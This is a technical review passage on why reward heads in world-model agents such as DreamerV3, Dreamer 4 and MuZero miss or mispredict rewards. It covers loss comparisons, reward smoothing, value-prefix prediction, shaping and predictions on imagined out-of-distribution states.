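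Collapse can also happen when rewards are present. MuDreamer uses batch normalization, which rescales each feature to a fixed spread across a batch, making it very hard for a feature to stay constant. Without it, the spread of the encoder's features shrank to zero on some control tasks, and the average score fell to 689.5. Morihira and colleagues found something similar with DreamerPro, which learns by matching differently shifted versions of an image. Without the shifts, it performed almost as poorly as a Dreamer agent with no image-based loss.

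Collapse also limits what researchers can conclude from prediction accuracy alone. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how closely a model's unrolled states match the encoded ones, and note that a collapsed model can do well on this measure. They therefore combine it with probes, which would reveal a constant state because no information can be decoded from it.

### Confining reward to part of the state

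If reward helps to sort information but tends to remove whatever doesn't help predict it, a designer can let it shape only part of the state. Jha and colleagues do this in CausalDreamer, which starts from a pretrained model of the Dreamer 4 type. The model's frozen tokenizer turns each frame into 4,096 numbers. Four small networks recode these into four groups of 1,024, one for each combination of controllable or not and relevant to reward or not. Only the networks for the controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. The four groups together must reconstruct the tokenizer's output, so the state can still hold information that doesn't help predict reward.

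To test the separation, Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes with two different backgrounds. The movements and rewards were identical, so ideally only the reward-irrelevant groups would change. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell into those groups, compared with 44% and 46% when the tokenizer's output was divided into parts of the same size. The separation is therefore partial, since 21% and 26% of the change still reached the groups meant for reward.

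The benefit for planning was modest. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the pretrained model. Extra training without the four groups gave 0.167, although with half as many episodes per task. On six altered tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 and the pretrained model averaged 0.246. CausalDreamer did better when the background or the object changed, but worse in all three mazes with a new layout. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in new environments. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

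The design also doesn't strictly confine reward information to the relevant groups. The planner uses a reward head in the dynamics model, separate from the reward predictor that shapes the groups. This head can read all four groups, so a new background can still change the predicted reward. The training loss encourages reward information to enter the relevant groups but doesn't penalize it in the others.

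This leakiness could even be useful when the reward changes. If the new reward depends on the color of a lamp that never mattered before, the color is probably in one of the reward-irrelevant groups. A new reward head that reads the whole state could use it, while one restricted to the old reward-relevant groups might not. Jha and colleagues changed backgrounds, objects and mazes but did not test a new reward in a familiar scene, so nobody has yet measured how much the information in the reward-irrelevant groups would help.

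## Why reward heads miss rewards that were in the data

DreamerV3's reward head can miss rewards even on real experience, where its input is the same kind of latent state as in training. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared predicted with true rewards over evaluation episodes in four environments. In RoboDesk, a robot arm must push one block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in a fixed order. In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to one orientation after another. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches each achievement. All four also give smaller rewards, but the most important ones are rare. RoboDesk and Hand, for example, give 300 for each completed subtask. The head predicted values near zero for many of these rare rewards, and in Crafter it missed most of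 them.

The policies performed poorly at the steps whose rewards the heads missed. In RoboDesk, where the head didn't reliably detect completion of the second task, the agent learned the first task and failed at the rest. In Earthmoving, where the head missed the reward for dumping, the agent often dropped rocks outside the truck. Poor reward prediction was at least part of the cause, because agents in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving learned faster and scored higher when Lee and colleagues changed only the reward targets. The effect can also run the other way, since a policy that rarely completes a task supplies few examples of its reward. Missed rewards may do less harm in the current DreamerV3, whose critic also learns from recorded rewards.

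### Does the loss favor predicting nothing?

Lee and colleagues suggest that squared error, the usual loss for reward heads, makes the head leave out rewards whose timing is uncertain. Suppose a reward of 1 will arrive at one of five steps, and the latent state doesn't indicate which. If the head predicts 1 at the wrong step, it has a squared error of 1 at that step and another 1 at the step where the reward arrives, for a total of 2. If it predicts zero throughout, the total is 1.

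If a reward of 1 falls on one of five steps and the head can't tell which, it can predict 0.2 at all five. The total squared error is then 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, compared with 1 for predicting no reward. With n possible steps, the error from spreading the reward evenly is 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1, although the advantage shrinks as n grows. Squared error therefore favors spreading the reward across the possible steps over predicting it all at one step or not at all. The five predictions also add up to 1, so an actor that sums predicted rewards gets nearly the right return.

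Other losses give a different comparison. The last column shows the cross-entropy of a two-hot head, assuming for simplicity that one of its bins is exactly at 1.

| Prediction over the five steps | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the wrong step (99% sure) | 2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| No reward at any step (99% sure) | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Reward spread evenly (20% at each step) | 0.80 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

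(The first two columns treat 99% as certainty.)

Of these losses, only absolute error favors predicting no reward when rewards are uncertain. Predicting the median minimizes it, and the median is zero whenever the chance of a reward at that step is below one half. This is consistent with a RoboDesk test in which absolute error made the agent perform much worse. Cross-entropy penalizes a missed reward more heavily than squared error does, and the penalty grows without limit as the head becomes more certain that no reward will come. Yet DreamerV3 missed these rewards while using the two-hot loss, which is a form of cross-entropy, so the loss alone cannot explain the misses.

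How the head converts its probabilities into a reward can still matter. If a reward of 300 has a 20% chance at each of five steps, averaging DreamerV3's bin positions gives 60 per step, which is correct. Cohen and colleagues instead average on the compressed symlog scale and then expand the result. Since symlog(300) is 5.71, this gives symexp(0.2 × 5.71), or about 2.1 per step. The predictions for the five steps then add up to about 11 instead of 300. If the DreamerV3 code behind the RoboDesk experiment averaged the same way, its predictions could have missed most of the bonus when the timing was uncertain. But the effect would be small in Crafter, where a reward of 1 would give 0.15 per step instead of 0.2.

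### Rarity, missing information and optimization

Rare rewards give the head few examples to learn from. If one step in a thousand has a reward of 1, a head that always predicts zero has an average squared error of only 0.001. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward. The agent did better in RoboDesk, though it learned more slowly than with their own method. Rarity is therefore only part of the problem. Oversampling also makes rewards more common in training than in play, which pushes predictions up in ambiguous states.

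Several later agents change the sampling too. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) replays episodes more often if they have high returns, large reconstruction losses or large value errors. Bierling reports faster learning, particularly with sparse rewards. Cohen and colleagues prioritize sequences on which the world model has a high loss, and give new sequences a high initial score so that the model trains on them soon. *WoVR* (2026) balances examples across 11 reward levels when training a separate reward model for robots. Hansen and Wang (2026) reproduced Dreamer 4 on 200 tasks in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* and found that sampling tasks equally worked better than reweighting the loss, although they measured the quality of the world model, not missed rewards.

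Hafner and colleagues also add training signal by training Dreamer 4's reward head to predict the current reward and the next eight, so every recorded success is a target for nine different latent states. The head has a separate output layer for each number of steps ahead, from zero to eight, so the prediction for the current step can remain exact.

A second possible cause is that the latent state lacks the information needed to predict the reward. In RoboDesk, the large reward comes when the block first touches the bin, and the camera image doesn't clearly show that moment. This cause could also apply in Crafter, even though Lee and colleagues call it deterministic and fully observable. Crafter rewards only the first time the agent does something, so the latent state has to record what the agent has already done. If the agent collects wood 20 times in an episode and the state doesn't record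 whether it has done so before, the best prediction each time is the average reward, 0.05.

The dynamics can also lose relevant objects. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, ran a frozen DreamerV3 model with an outside policy and found sequences in which the ball vanished. A reward head cannot predict when a point will be scored if the state has lost the ball. They added a second reconstruction loss that averages the error over only the ball's pixels, so the ball's small size doesn't shrink the loss. The ball then stayed visible in the sequence they show. New policies trained on images from the model also scored higher in the real game, −13.4 instead of −19.2 on a scale from −21 to 21. This supports the idea that small objects get too little training signal, though the low final score means that other errors remained.

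Lee and colleagues enlarged the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280, without changing the rest of the world model, and this had a negligible effect. The head's capacity was therefore not the main limit. The latent state could still be missing information needed to predict the rewards, since a larger head reads the same latent state.

The effect of optimization is harder to isolate. DreamerV3's reward head starts by predicting zero everywhere, which is already right for almost every step. HarmonyDream's gains from weighting the reward loss more heavily suggest that default training leaves some predictable rewards unlearned. Nobody has separated this effect from those of rarity and missing information in the four environments where DreamerV3 missed rewards.

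### Smoothing rewards over time

DreamSmooth makes the targets easier to predict. At the end of each episode, it replaces every reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, where Σᵢ fᵢ = 1

The agent then trains only on these smoothed rewards. With Gaussian smoothing, the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps, so a reward of 1 becomes a bump with a peak of about 0.13. Predicting this bump one step late gives a squared error of about 0.005, while predicting zero gives 0.094. Smoothing therefore reduces the error of a prediction that is one step late from twice that of predicting zero to about an eighteenth of it.

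Smoothing also makes nonzero rewards less rare. It spreads a bonus of 300 across neighboring steps, leaving 17 steps with a reward above 1. Because the two-hot loss gives gradients of similar size for large and small rewards, the head gets many useful examples instead of one. The method's success could therefore come from reduced rarity, so it is not specific evidence for the timing explanation.

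Lee and colleagues found that smoothing helped in RoboDesk with all three losses. In Hand, it also improved two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO. On standard control tasks and Atari, where predicting reward is easier, it made little difference.

Whether smoothing keeps the same policy optimal depends on which rewards go into the average. An exponential moving average uses only past rewards, so part of each reward arrives late. If that part is multiplied by 1/γ for each step of delay, which cancels the discounting, the optimal policy stays optimal. In the proof, the state includes its history because the smoothed reward depends on earlier events. Smoothing can then be written as potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state and never changes which policies are optimal.

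Gaussian and uniform smoothing also use future rewards, so part of each reward appears before the step where the agent received it. Lee and colleagues argue that the optimal policy stays the same here too, because the smoothed rewards of a whole episode have the same discounted sum as the original ones. This equality fails near the end of an episode, where their code fills the averaging window by repeating the last reward. With uniform smoothing over nine steps, a reward of 1 on the last step produces smoothed rewards that add up to 15/9, or about 1.67.

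Another problem is that smoothing makes the reward at a state depend on what the agent does next, so the head can only learn an average over what past policies did from there. The Gaussian weights place about 43% of a reward on steps before the event that earns it. If past policies usually finished the task from a state, the head can predict this early reward even in an imagined rollout where the agent turns away.

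*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that smoothing helped another model-based agent in most environments once training had stabilized, but hurt performance considerably when used from the start. It also hurt in the most complex environment, where it drew the agent toward states with negative rewards.

### Better predictions and a lower score in Crafter

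In Crafter, DreamSmooth predicted rewards more often than ordinary DreamerV3 for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. But the test was easier for DreamSmooth, because a prediction counted if it exceeded half of the target at the exact step, and smoothing lowers the target. For an isolated reward of 1, ordinary DreamerV3 had to predict more than 0.5, while a head trained with Gaussian smoothing needed only about 0.07. If the reward was equally likely at each of five steps, ordinary DreamerV3 would fail the test by correctly predicting 0.2 at each one. A head trained with smoothing would pass even if it always predicted 0.1.

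Gaussian and uniform smoothing improved the reward predictions but lowered the agent's score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to false positives (predicted rewards that never came), which their test of 19 achievements did not count. To check this, they trained agents with uniform smoothing that used only past rewards or only future ones. Of the uniform variants, agents trained with past rewards scored highest, those with symmetric smoothing second, and those with future rewards lowest. In five evaluation episodes, the heads trained on smoothing that included future rewards also produced many false positives. Ordinary DreamerV3 produced few but missed many real rewards. The order of the scores fits the explanation, although the experiment changed the timing of rewards as well as the number of false positives.

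Research on language models suggests why false positives might do more harm than misses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a system that generates many answers and keeps one that a reward model accepts. If 1% of answers are correct and the reward model accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of accepted answers are correct, however many the system generates. If the model instead rejects half of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones, the system eventually accepts a correct answer as it generates more.

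*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) found a similar imbalance in simulated tasks. Correcting only false successes removed 72 to 90% of the error in the training signal that compares attempts, while correcting only false failures removed 9 to 25%. False successes were also several times more common in those tasks, but in another environment false failures were about twice as common as false successes, so the more damaging type may differ between environments.

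Misses can be just as damaging when they are systematic. If the head misses half of all successes at random, the actor still gets a reward for the other half, but more imagined attempts don't help if the head always misses the second task in RoboDesk. The stalled policies there are consistent with this.

Some systems reduce false positives by requiring more confidence. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge robot videos and counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labeled attempts, this produced substantially fewer false positives than accepting the model's direct answer. In a Dreamer head, the same rule would also remove correct low predictions for rewards with uncertain timing.

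### Predicting the sum instead of each reward

EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, addressed uncertain timing earlier. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced it, gives an example from Pong. If the agent's paddle stays still while the ball approaches, it is hard to predict the exact step at which the agent will lose the point, but easy to predict that the agent will have lost it some steps later. The tree search needs only the discounted sum of rewards along a path.

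EfficientZero directly predicts this sum, called the value prefix. A small recurrent network reads the unrolled latent states in order and outputs the sum so far after each one. Training covers only five steps, so during deeper searches the program resets the network's memory every five steps.

In principle, a per-step head could do equally well by predicting 0.2 at each of the five possible steps, since those predictions also add up to 1. The EfficientZero paper compared the two methods by training both on the same 100,000 steps of Pong. Per-step prediction had the lower training loss, but value-prefix prediction had a much smaller error on held-out data after five steps of unrolling. The per-step head had apparently memorized when points fell in the training episodes, which does not help with new ones. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a head can predict rewards, even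 for the kind of experience it learned from.

Removing the value prefix lowered EfficientZero's mean score on 26 Atari games from 194% to 148% of the human level, and its median from 109% to 55%, after about two hours of play per game. The prefix helped mostly early in training. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of agents related to MuZero, reported less favorable results when it compared EfficientZero with a MuZero agent that had the same latent-prediction loss but predicted single rewards. EfficientZero did better in two of six Atari games, about the same in the other four, and much worse in some environments with sparse rewards.

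### Adding a signal between rewards

Smoothing and summing help the head with nearby rewards. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect reward head gives little guidance when success is the only reward. It builds mainly on TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead in most of the paper's experiments. If the goal is farther away, every candidate plan has a predicted reward of zero, and the planner must rely on value estimates that may also be flat.

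SLOPE therefore trains the reward head on a shaped reward,

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the agent's own estimate of the value of a state, taken from a slowly updated copy of the value network. Suppose Φ were exactly right in the corridor example, with cell A two steps from the goal, cell B one step from it, and γ = 0.95. A then has a value of 0.95 and B a value of 1. Moving from A to B gives a shaped reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0, while staying in A gives 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.0475. The head now has something to learn at every step, and the planner can tell a useful action from a wasted one before the reward is within reach. For any fixed Φ, the optimal policy is unchanged.

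Early in training, however, value estimates are often too low because successes are rare. SLOPE corrects for this with mild optimism by weighting underestimates at 0.55 in the value loss and overestimates at 0.45. Stronger optimism lowered performance. In two tests that separated the components, shaping produced most of the improvement. Optimism raised the final success rate on one task and mainly sped up learning on the other. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) also found that an optimistic version of DreamerV3 did better on some sparse-reward control tasks, but only if the optimism was mild.

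On five simulated robot tasks, SLOPE averaged a 92% success rate, MoDem 55% and TD-MPC2 0%. SLOPE and MoDem, a similar agent without shaping or optimism, started with 5 to 100 demonstrations per task, while TD-MPC2 had none. Li and colleagues also added Gaussian smoothing to MoDem and found no significant gain on tasks that reward only success. They argue that smoothing spreads a rare signal over nearby steps but cannot provide guidance far from the goal. Smoothing worked well on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, which all give some reward for progress.

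Li and colleagues' version of DreamerV3 leaves the reward head's training unchanged and adds the shaping term to the head's predictions during imagined rollouts. This improved learning on two robot tasks and in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The shaping term gives the actor more guidance toward states with high estimated value, but it does not restore the reward for reaching the goal if the head misses it.

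## What the reward head predicts on imagined states outside the data

When DreamerV3 mispredicts a reward on real experience, comparing the prediction with the recorded reward reveals the error. An imagined step has no recorded reward, so the natural standard is the reward the environment would have given if the agent had taken the same actions from the same starting point. A prediction can be wrong by that standard for three reasons.

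The dynamics model may predict a familiar latent state that is the wrong one for the imagined actions. In HarmonyDream's lever example, if the model wrongly predicts a raised lever and the reward head predicts a reward, the head's prediction is correct for the imagined state, so retraining the head would not help.

The imagined state may instead combine familiar features in a new way, such as an open door in a dark room when the data contains open doors only in lit rooms. Even if the dynamics model is perfect, the recorded rewards do not determine the reward for this combination.

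Finally, the latent vector may not correspond to any situation. One part might place a ball on the left of the screen while another places it on the right. Schrittwieser and colleagues never require MuZero's latent states to match real ones, and de Vries and colleagues found that unrolled states drift into regions where the encoder places no states. Such states do no harm if training covers them. For example, when MuZero's search continues past the end of a game, the model has learned what to predict because training treats the final state as one that repeats forever.

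### A door and a light

Suppose that in all the data a door is open exactly when a light is on, and that the reward is 1 at those times and 0 otherwise. The latent state has an entry for each feature. The door's entry is 1 when the door is open, the light's entry is 3 when the light is on, and otherwise they are 0. A linear reward head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results. It fits the data perfectly if

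w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 3 = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. For example, (1, 0) uses only the door, and (0, 1/3) uses only the light. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.1, 0.3). Plain gradient descent from zero weights converges to it because every update adds a multiple of the input (1, 3) to the weights.

This head predicts 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for an open door in the dark and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for a closed door with the light on. If both entries had size 1, the weights would be (0.5, 0.5) and both predictions would be 0.5. If the door entry has size a and the light entry has size b, the head predicts a²/(a² + b²) for the door alone and b²/(a² + b²) for the light alone. The head relies more on the light because the encoder represents it with a larger number, even though nothing in the rewards favors it.

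| | Open door, light off | Closed door, light on |
|---|---|---|
| True reward if only the door matters | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if only the light matters | 0 | 1 |
| True reward if both are necessary | 0 | 0 |
| True reward if either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest-weight head, sizes 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Smallest-weight head, equal sizes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules agree with the data, so no training method can determine from these rewards which one is true. The reward head's predictions for these two rooms depend on the representation and on details of training. DreamerV3's optimizer, like Adam, rescales the gradient on each weight. With this rescaling, both weights in the example would grow at the same speed and stop at 0.25, giving predictions of 0.25 and 0.75. A real reward head has hidden layers and could predict almost anything for these two rooms.

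Joint training does not correct the imbalance, because the reward gradient on each entry of the latent state is proportional to the head's weight on that entry. With the weights (0.1, 0.3), the gradient changes the two entries in a 1:3 ratio, the same ratio they already have.

### Features that never come apart

An encoder could also merge the door and the light into one entry that is 1 when both are on. On the data, the reward head would still be right, the decoder could draw both the door and the light from that entry, and the next state would be as predictable as before. Merging even lowers Dreamer's KL loss if the dynamics cannot predict whether the next room will be lit, because each separate code for this adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

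If the latent state merges the door and the light into one feature, the reward head cannot predict a separate reward for an open door in the dark. The encoder still maps such a room to some latent state. If it happens to respond only to the light, a dark room gets the same latent state whether its door is open or closed, and any reward head must predict the same reward for both.

Reconstruction therefore prepares the state for new combinations of features only if some observations show one feature without the other. Video without rewards can supply these observations. If a few recordings show an open door in the dark, the decoder needs separate information about the door and the light, so training pushes the encoder to represent them separately, though the reward data still doesn't establish which of the two determines the reward.

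*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a case like this in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated. An agent that relies on the paddle instead of the ball plays well until the opponent moves differently, and then fails to return the ball.

Actions can be tied to states in the same way. *AnyGoal* (2026) notes that if a single deterministic policy collected the data, a model of the dynamics can ignore the action and still have zero training error, because each state always came with the same action. The argument also applies to MuZero's reward head, which takes a state and an action as input. If an agent in the corridor always walked forward, a head that predicts a reward of 1 in the last cell before the goal, whatever the action, fits the data perfectly but also predicts 1 for standing still there. *AnyGoal*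 therefore tests models on familiar features combined with actions the policy did not choose.

MuZero's data are more varied than this because it samples its Atari moves from the visit counts of the search, but the variety shrinks over training. Schrittwieser and colleagues sample moves in proportion to the counts at first, and in proportion to the fourth power of the counts by the end. If the search visits one action 40 times and another 10 times, the agent takes the second action 20% of the time early in training and about 0.4% of the time at the end.

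Language-based tasks offer some evidence that separate features help. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts rewards from a description of the world divided into factors, without training on rewards from the tested tasks. The predictions were compared with the true reward using the EPIC distance, which ignores differences between reward functions that cannot change the best policy. This distance was 60% lower than for a trained reward model, but only 8% lower than for a language model asked to judge progress. So the factors may account for only part of the advantage over the trained model, and the rest may come from not depending on one set of recorded rewards.

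### How well MuZero predicts rewards for other actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured MuZero's predicted rewards along action sequences that the agent was likely or unlikely to choose. They used three environments with deterministic dynamics and full observations, the setting MuZero was designed for: Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole; Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely; and Breakout. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps in Cart Pole, 30 for a million steps in Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps in Breakout, and saved every agent's network at several points during training.

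Their measure compares the discounted sum of h real rewards with the sum the model predicts:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ ûₖ |, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here r is the reward the environment gives, and û is the reward MuZero predicts after encoding only the first state and unrolling the same actions. He et al. call this a value prediction error, but it doesn't use MuZero's learned value function. If the model predicts a reward two steps late but still within the horizon, the two sums are almost equal, so the mistiming adds little to the error.

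They first measured the error for the policy that had collected the data, on states from the agent's own play. The longest horizon was the number of steps the model was unrolled in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments. Some growth is expected, because a sum with more terms can be off by more. Still, the errors mean that MuZero's models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy they learned from.

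He and colleagues next tested all possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences from each state by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. This held in every environment and throughout training, and the trend seemed to become clearer later on. They suggest this was because the policy had become more deterministic by then. An agent that rarely deviates from its usual actions collects few rewards that could correct its predictions about other actions.

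Unlikely sequences may also be harder to predict for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so a model that always predicts 1 is wrong only for sequences that topple the pole. Many unlikely sequences are also ones that a sensible agent would have no reason to evaluate.

The third experiment avoids the second problem by testing policies the agent actually used. He and colleagues took the model from one point in training and had it predict the rewards of the agent's policy from another point. Models were most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when predicting the rewards of later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards within five steps. If a model doesn't predict that a better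 policy earns more, planning with that model is unlikely to find it. The bound that Grimm and colleagues proved covers only the policy that collected the data, and these results suggest that models are also most accurate for that policy in practice.

In all three experiments, the error could arise because the unrolled state represents the wrong situation, because the model predicts the wrong reward for the right situation, or both. To separate these causes, an experimenter could carry out the unlikely actions in the real environment, encode what the agent then observes, and have the model predict only the next reward. A large error would point to the reward prediction or the encoder, and a small one to the unrolling. He et al. did not run this test. Their near-zero errors over short horizons suggest that MuZero predicts reward well from encoded states for usual actions, but don't show how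 well it does for unusual ones.

### Searching beyond the agent's usual actions

He and colleagues then tested how much the errors limit planning. They ran the same tree search with MuZero's learned model and with the true simulator, guiding each with either the learned policy prior or a uniform prior, which favors no action. To test the model on its own, they replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search paths with random rollouts, which continue a path with random actions and add up the rewards.

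| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps unrolled in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Planning horizon in the test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Learned model, uniform prior | works partly, far below the true simulator | fails | fails |
| Learned model, policy prior, many simulations | better than the prior alone | better than the prior alone | no better than the prior alone |

Even where search with the learned model improved on the policy prior, the improvement was small compared with what the true simulator allowed.

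The long horizons probably contributed to these failures. The test horizon was 1.6 times the training length in Cart Pole, where the free search partly worked, but more than 6 times in Breakout and almost 13 times in Lunar Lander. MuZero ordinarily avoids such long rollouts by using its value function. Despite these failures, search with the value function performed substantially better than the policy prior alone throughout training.

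The results do suggest that, besides saving time, the policy prior offers rough protection against states outside the data, although it was not designed for this. With the true simulator, the policy prior's advantage over the uniform one shrank as the search ran more simulations, but with the learned model it did not shrink as quickly. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found that the reward error along the paths the search had tried was smaller with the policy prior, which kept the search closer to familiar actions.

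In the original MuZero work, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search at test time helped only slightly in Atari, and that the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations per move. They suggest that model inaccuracy may have been the reason. A fully trained agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. In Go, where MuZero has no reward loss, search with the learned model performed about as well as search with the real rules, even with about 100 times as much thinking time as in training.

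He et al. speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a better representation of values and policies, and less by helping it find new plans. They also caution against applying their results to agents trained with other losses. They did not test reconstruction or latent-prediction losses, which might generalize better when data are scarce.

### From posterior to prior states in Dreamer

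Dreamer trains its reward head on posterior latent states but applies it to prior ones during imagination. A prior state can differ from what really happened without being a mistake, because the future may be uncertain. For this reason, when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared DreamerV3's imagined states with those it infers from real observations, they replayed the recorded actions 500 times from the same starting state and averaged the results. The reward head, however, receives one sampled future at a time rather than an average.

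Sampling can also produce new combinations of features. The stochastic state z consists of 32 variables, and the dynamics predictor samples each one independently given h. Suppose the agent is about to enter a room that is equally likely to have the door open and the light on or the door closed and the light off. If separate variables encode the door and the light, independent sampling produces all four combinations equally often, so half of the imagined rooms have a combination that never occurred. The encoder also samples the variables independently, but it has the image as input, so it rarely produces a combination that doesn't match the room.

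The linear head from the example still gets the average right. Its four predictions are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and their mean, 0.5, is the true expected reward. A nonlinear head that also fits the data perfectly may get the average wrong. One that predicts a reward only when both features are present averages 0.25, and one that predicts a reward when at least one is present averages 0.75.

DreamerV3's reward head has some protection against a single wrong code. To keep the KL loss stable, DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities of every latent variable, in both the encoder and the dynamics predictor. With 32 variables, about 27% of latent states contain at least one code drawn from the uniform part. The reward head is therefore trained on states with stray codes, but not on errors that affect many codes at once or build up in the memory h.

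*Biased Dreams* (2026) measured how the shift affects predicted reward. It tested two versions of the type of model Dreamer uses, one with categorical variables as in DreamerV3, and compared their predictions with the rewards the environment gave for the same actions, using 5,000 samples at each time step. The reward predictions were accurate when the models could update their state with observations, but systematically too high when they could not.

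*Biased Dreams* attributes the error to imagined rollouts drifting toward regions of the latent space that the data cover well. In tasks with frequent rewards, those regions seem to be ones where the agent performs well. If so, the reward head is probably predicting correctly for familiar states that the agent would not really have reached, and the error comes from the dynamics model. A check that flags only unfamiliar latent states would miss this error.

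*Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests the head more directly. Its DreamerV3 agents search mazes for one target after another and receive a reward for reaching each. Li and colleagues took recorded episodes, started from a posterior state, and let the model predict the next 15 steps from the recorded actions alone. They then checked whether predicted reward rose around the step where the agent had reached its target in the recording. Their score is the reward predicted in the three steps around the arrival minus the reward typically predicted over three steps without an arrival. A score of 0 means that the head did not anticipate the arrival. The score is not a percentage and can exceed 1.

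All agents kept an explicit record of where they had seen each target. In the three versions below, the policy and the critic took this record as input during imagination, and the record changed with the agent's imagined movements. The versions differed only in their treatment of the reward head.

| Reward head | Memory Maze, target visible | Memory Maze, target remembered | MiniWorld, target visible | MiniWorld, target remembered |
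|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on posterior states | 0.454 | 0.053 | 0.556 | 0.277 |
| Also trained on prior states | 0.482 | 0.154 | 0.582 | 0.447 |
| Also given the record of targets | 0.679 | 0.587 | 0.860 | 0.787 |

With ordinary training, the head predicted many rewards for targets that were in view at the start, but in Memory Maze it predicted almost none for targets that were out of view. Li and colleagues also trained the head on prior states, which helped somewhat. They rolled the model forward along recorded actions and trained the head to predict the real rewards, with a stop-gradient so that the loss changed only the head. Direct access to the target's position helped far more in Memory Maze, apparently because the main problem there was that the imagined state lacked information the head needed, which training the head could not supply.

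Better predictions did not always improve control. Training the head on prior states raised the average return in MiniWorld from 18.09 to 20.83, made no clear difference in the smaller Memory Maze, and lowered the return in the larger one from 23.37 to 18.98. Adding the record of targets raised the return in the larger maze to 30.37, but the further gain in MiniWorld was too small to distinguish from chance.

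In another version, Li and colleagues gave the reward head the record but did not update it during imagined rollouts. Return in MiniWorld fell to 3.37, compared with 18.52 for similar agents whose reward head had no access to the record. The head had trained on real steps, where the target distance changed as the agent moved, but in imagination the distance stayed fixed while the latent state changed. This unfamiliar combination of individually familiar inputs probably explains much of the drop in return.

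These tests use actions that trained agents took, because only those have recorded rewards. They measure the shift from posterior to prior states well, but they don't cover rollouts in which a policy acts in new ways.

### Small probabilities of large rewards

Because DreamerV3's bins are exponentially spaced, a small probability on a large-valued bin can also inflate the predicted reward on unfamiliar states. If the head puts a probability of 0.001 on a bin near symexp(10), which is about 22,025, and the rest on 0, the predicted reward is about 22. In a game where an ordinary success gives 1 point, this imagined step would count as much as 22 successes.

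Training does little to prevent such an error. As Hafner and colleagues note, the loss depends on the probabilities of the bins but not on their positions. If the true reward is 0, the loss from misplacing a probability of 0.001 is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, whether it is on a bin at 1 or at 22,025. With the bin at 22,025, a squared-error loss would be about 242. To keep the contribution of that bin below 0.01, the head must assign it a probability below about one in two million. On states outside the data, no loss corrects that probability.

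MuZero averages on its compressed scale and expands the result afterward, as Cohen and colleagues do with Dreamer's scale. This makes small probabilities much less important:

| How the head computes the reward | Prediction with probability 0.001 on 22,025 and the rest on 0 |
|---|---|
| Average of the bin positions (DreamerV3) | 22 |
| Average on MuZero's scale, then expansion | 0.37 |
| Average on the symlog scale, then expansion | 0.01 |

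DreamerV3's method is right when the probabilities are right, and it is the most sensitive of the three when they are not.

DreamerV3's zero initialization removes part of the risk because all bins start with the same weights. Bins that no recorded reward has fallen on or next to then receive identical updates, so their probabilities stay equal to one another on every latent state, familiar or not. If no recorded reward came near 22,025 or −22,025, the contributions of the bins around those values cancel. The overreaction therefore requires rewards of that size to have occurred with one sign, as in a game that usually gives single points and occasionally a huge bonus. The arithmetic shows that it can happen there but not how often.

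### Dreamer 4 and success in imagined scenes

Hafner and colleagues state on the Dreamer 4 project page that the reward model identifies success in imagined scenarios, but they give no error rate. The paper's experiments measure the quality of predicted video and the agent's performance, but none evaluates the reward head separately.

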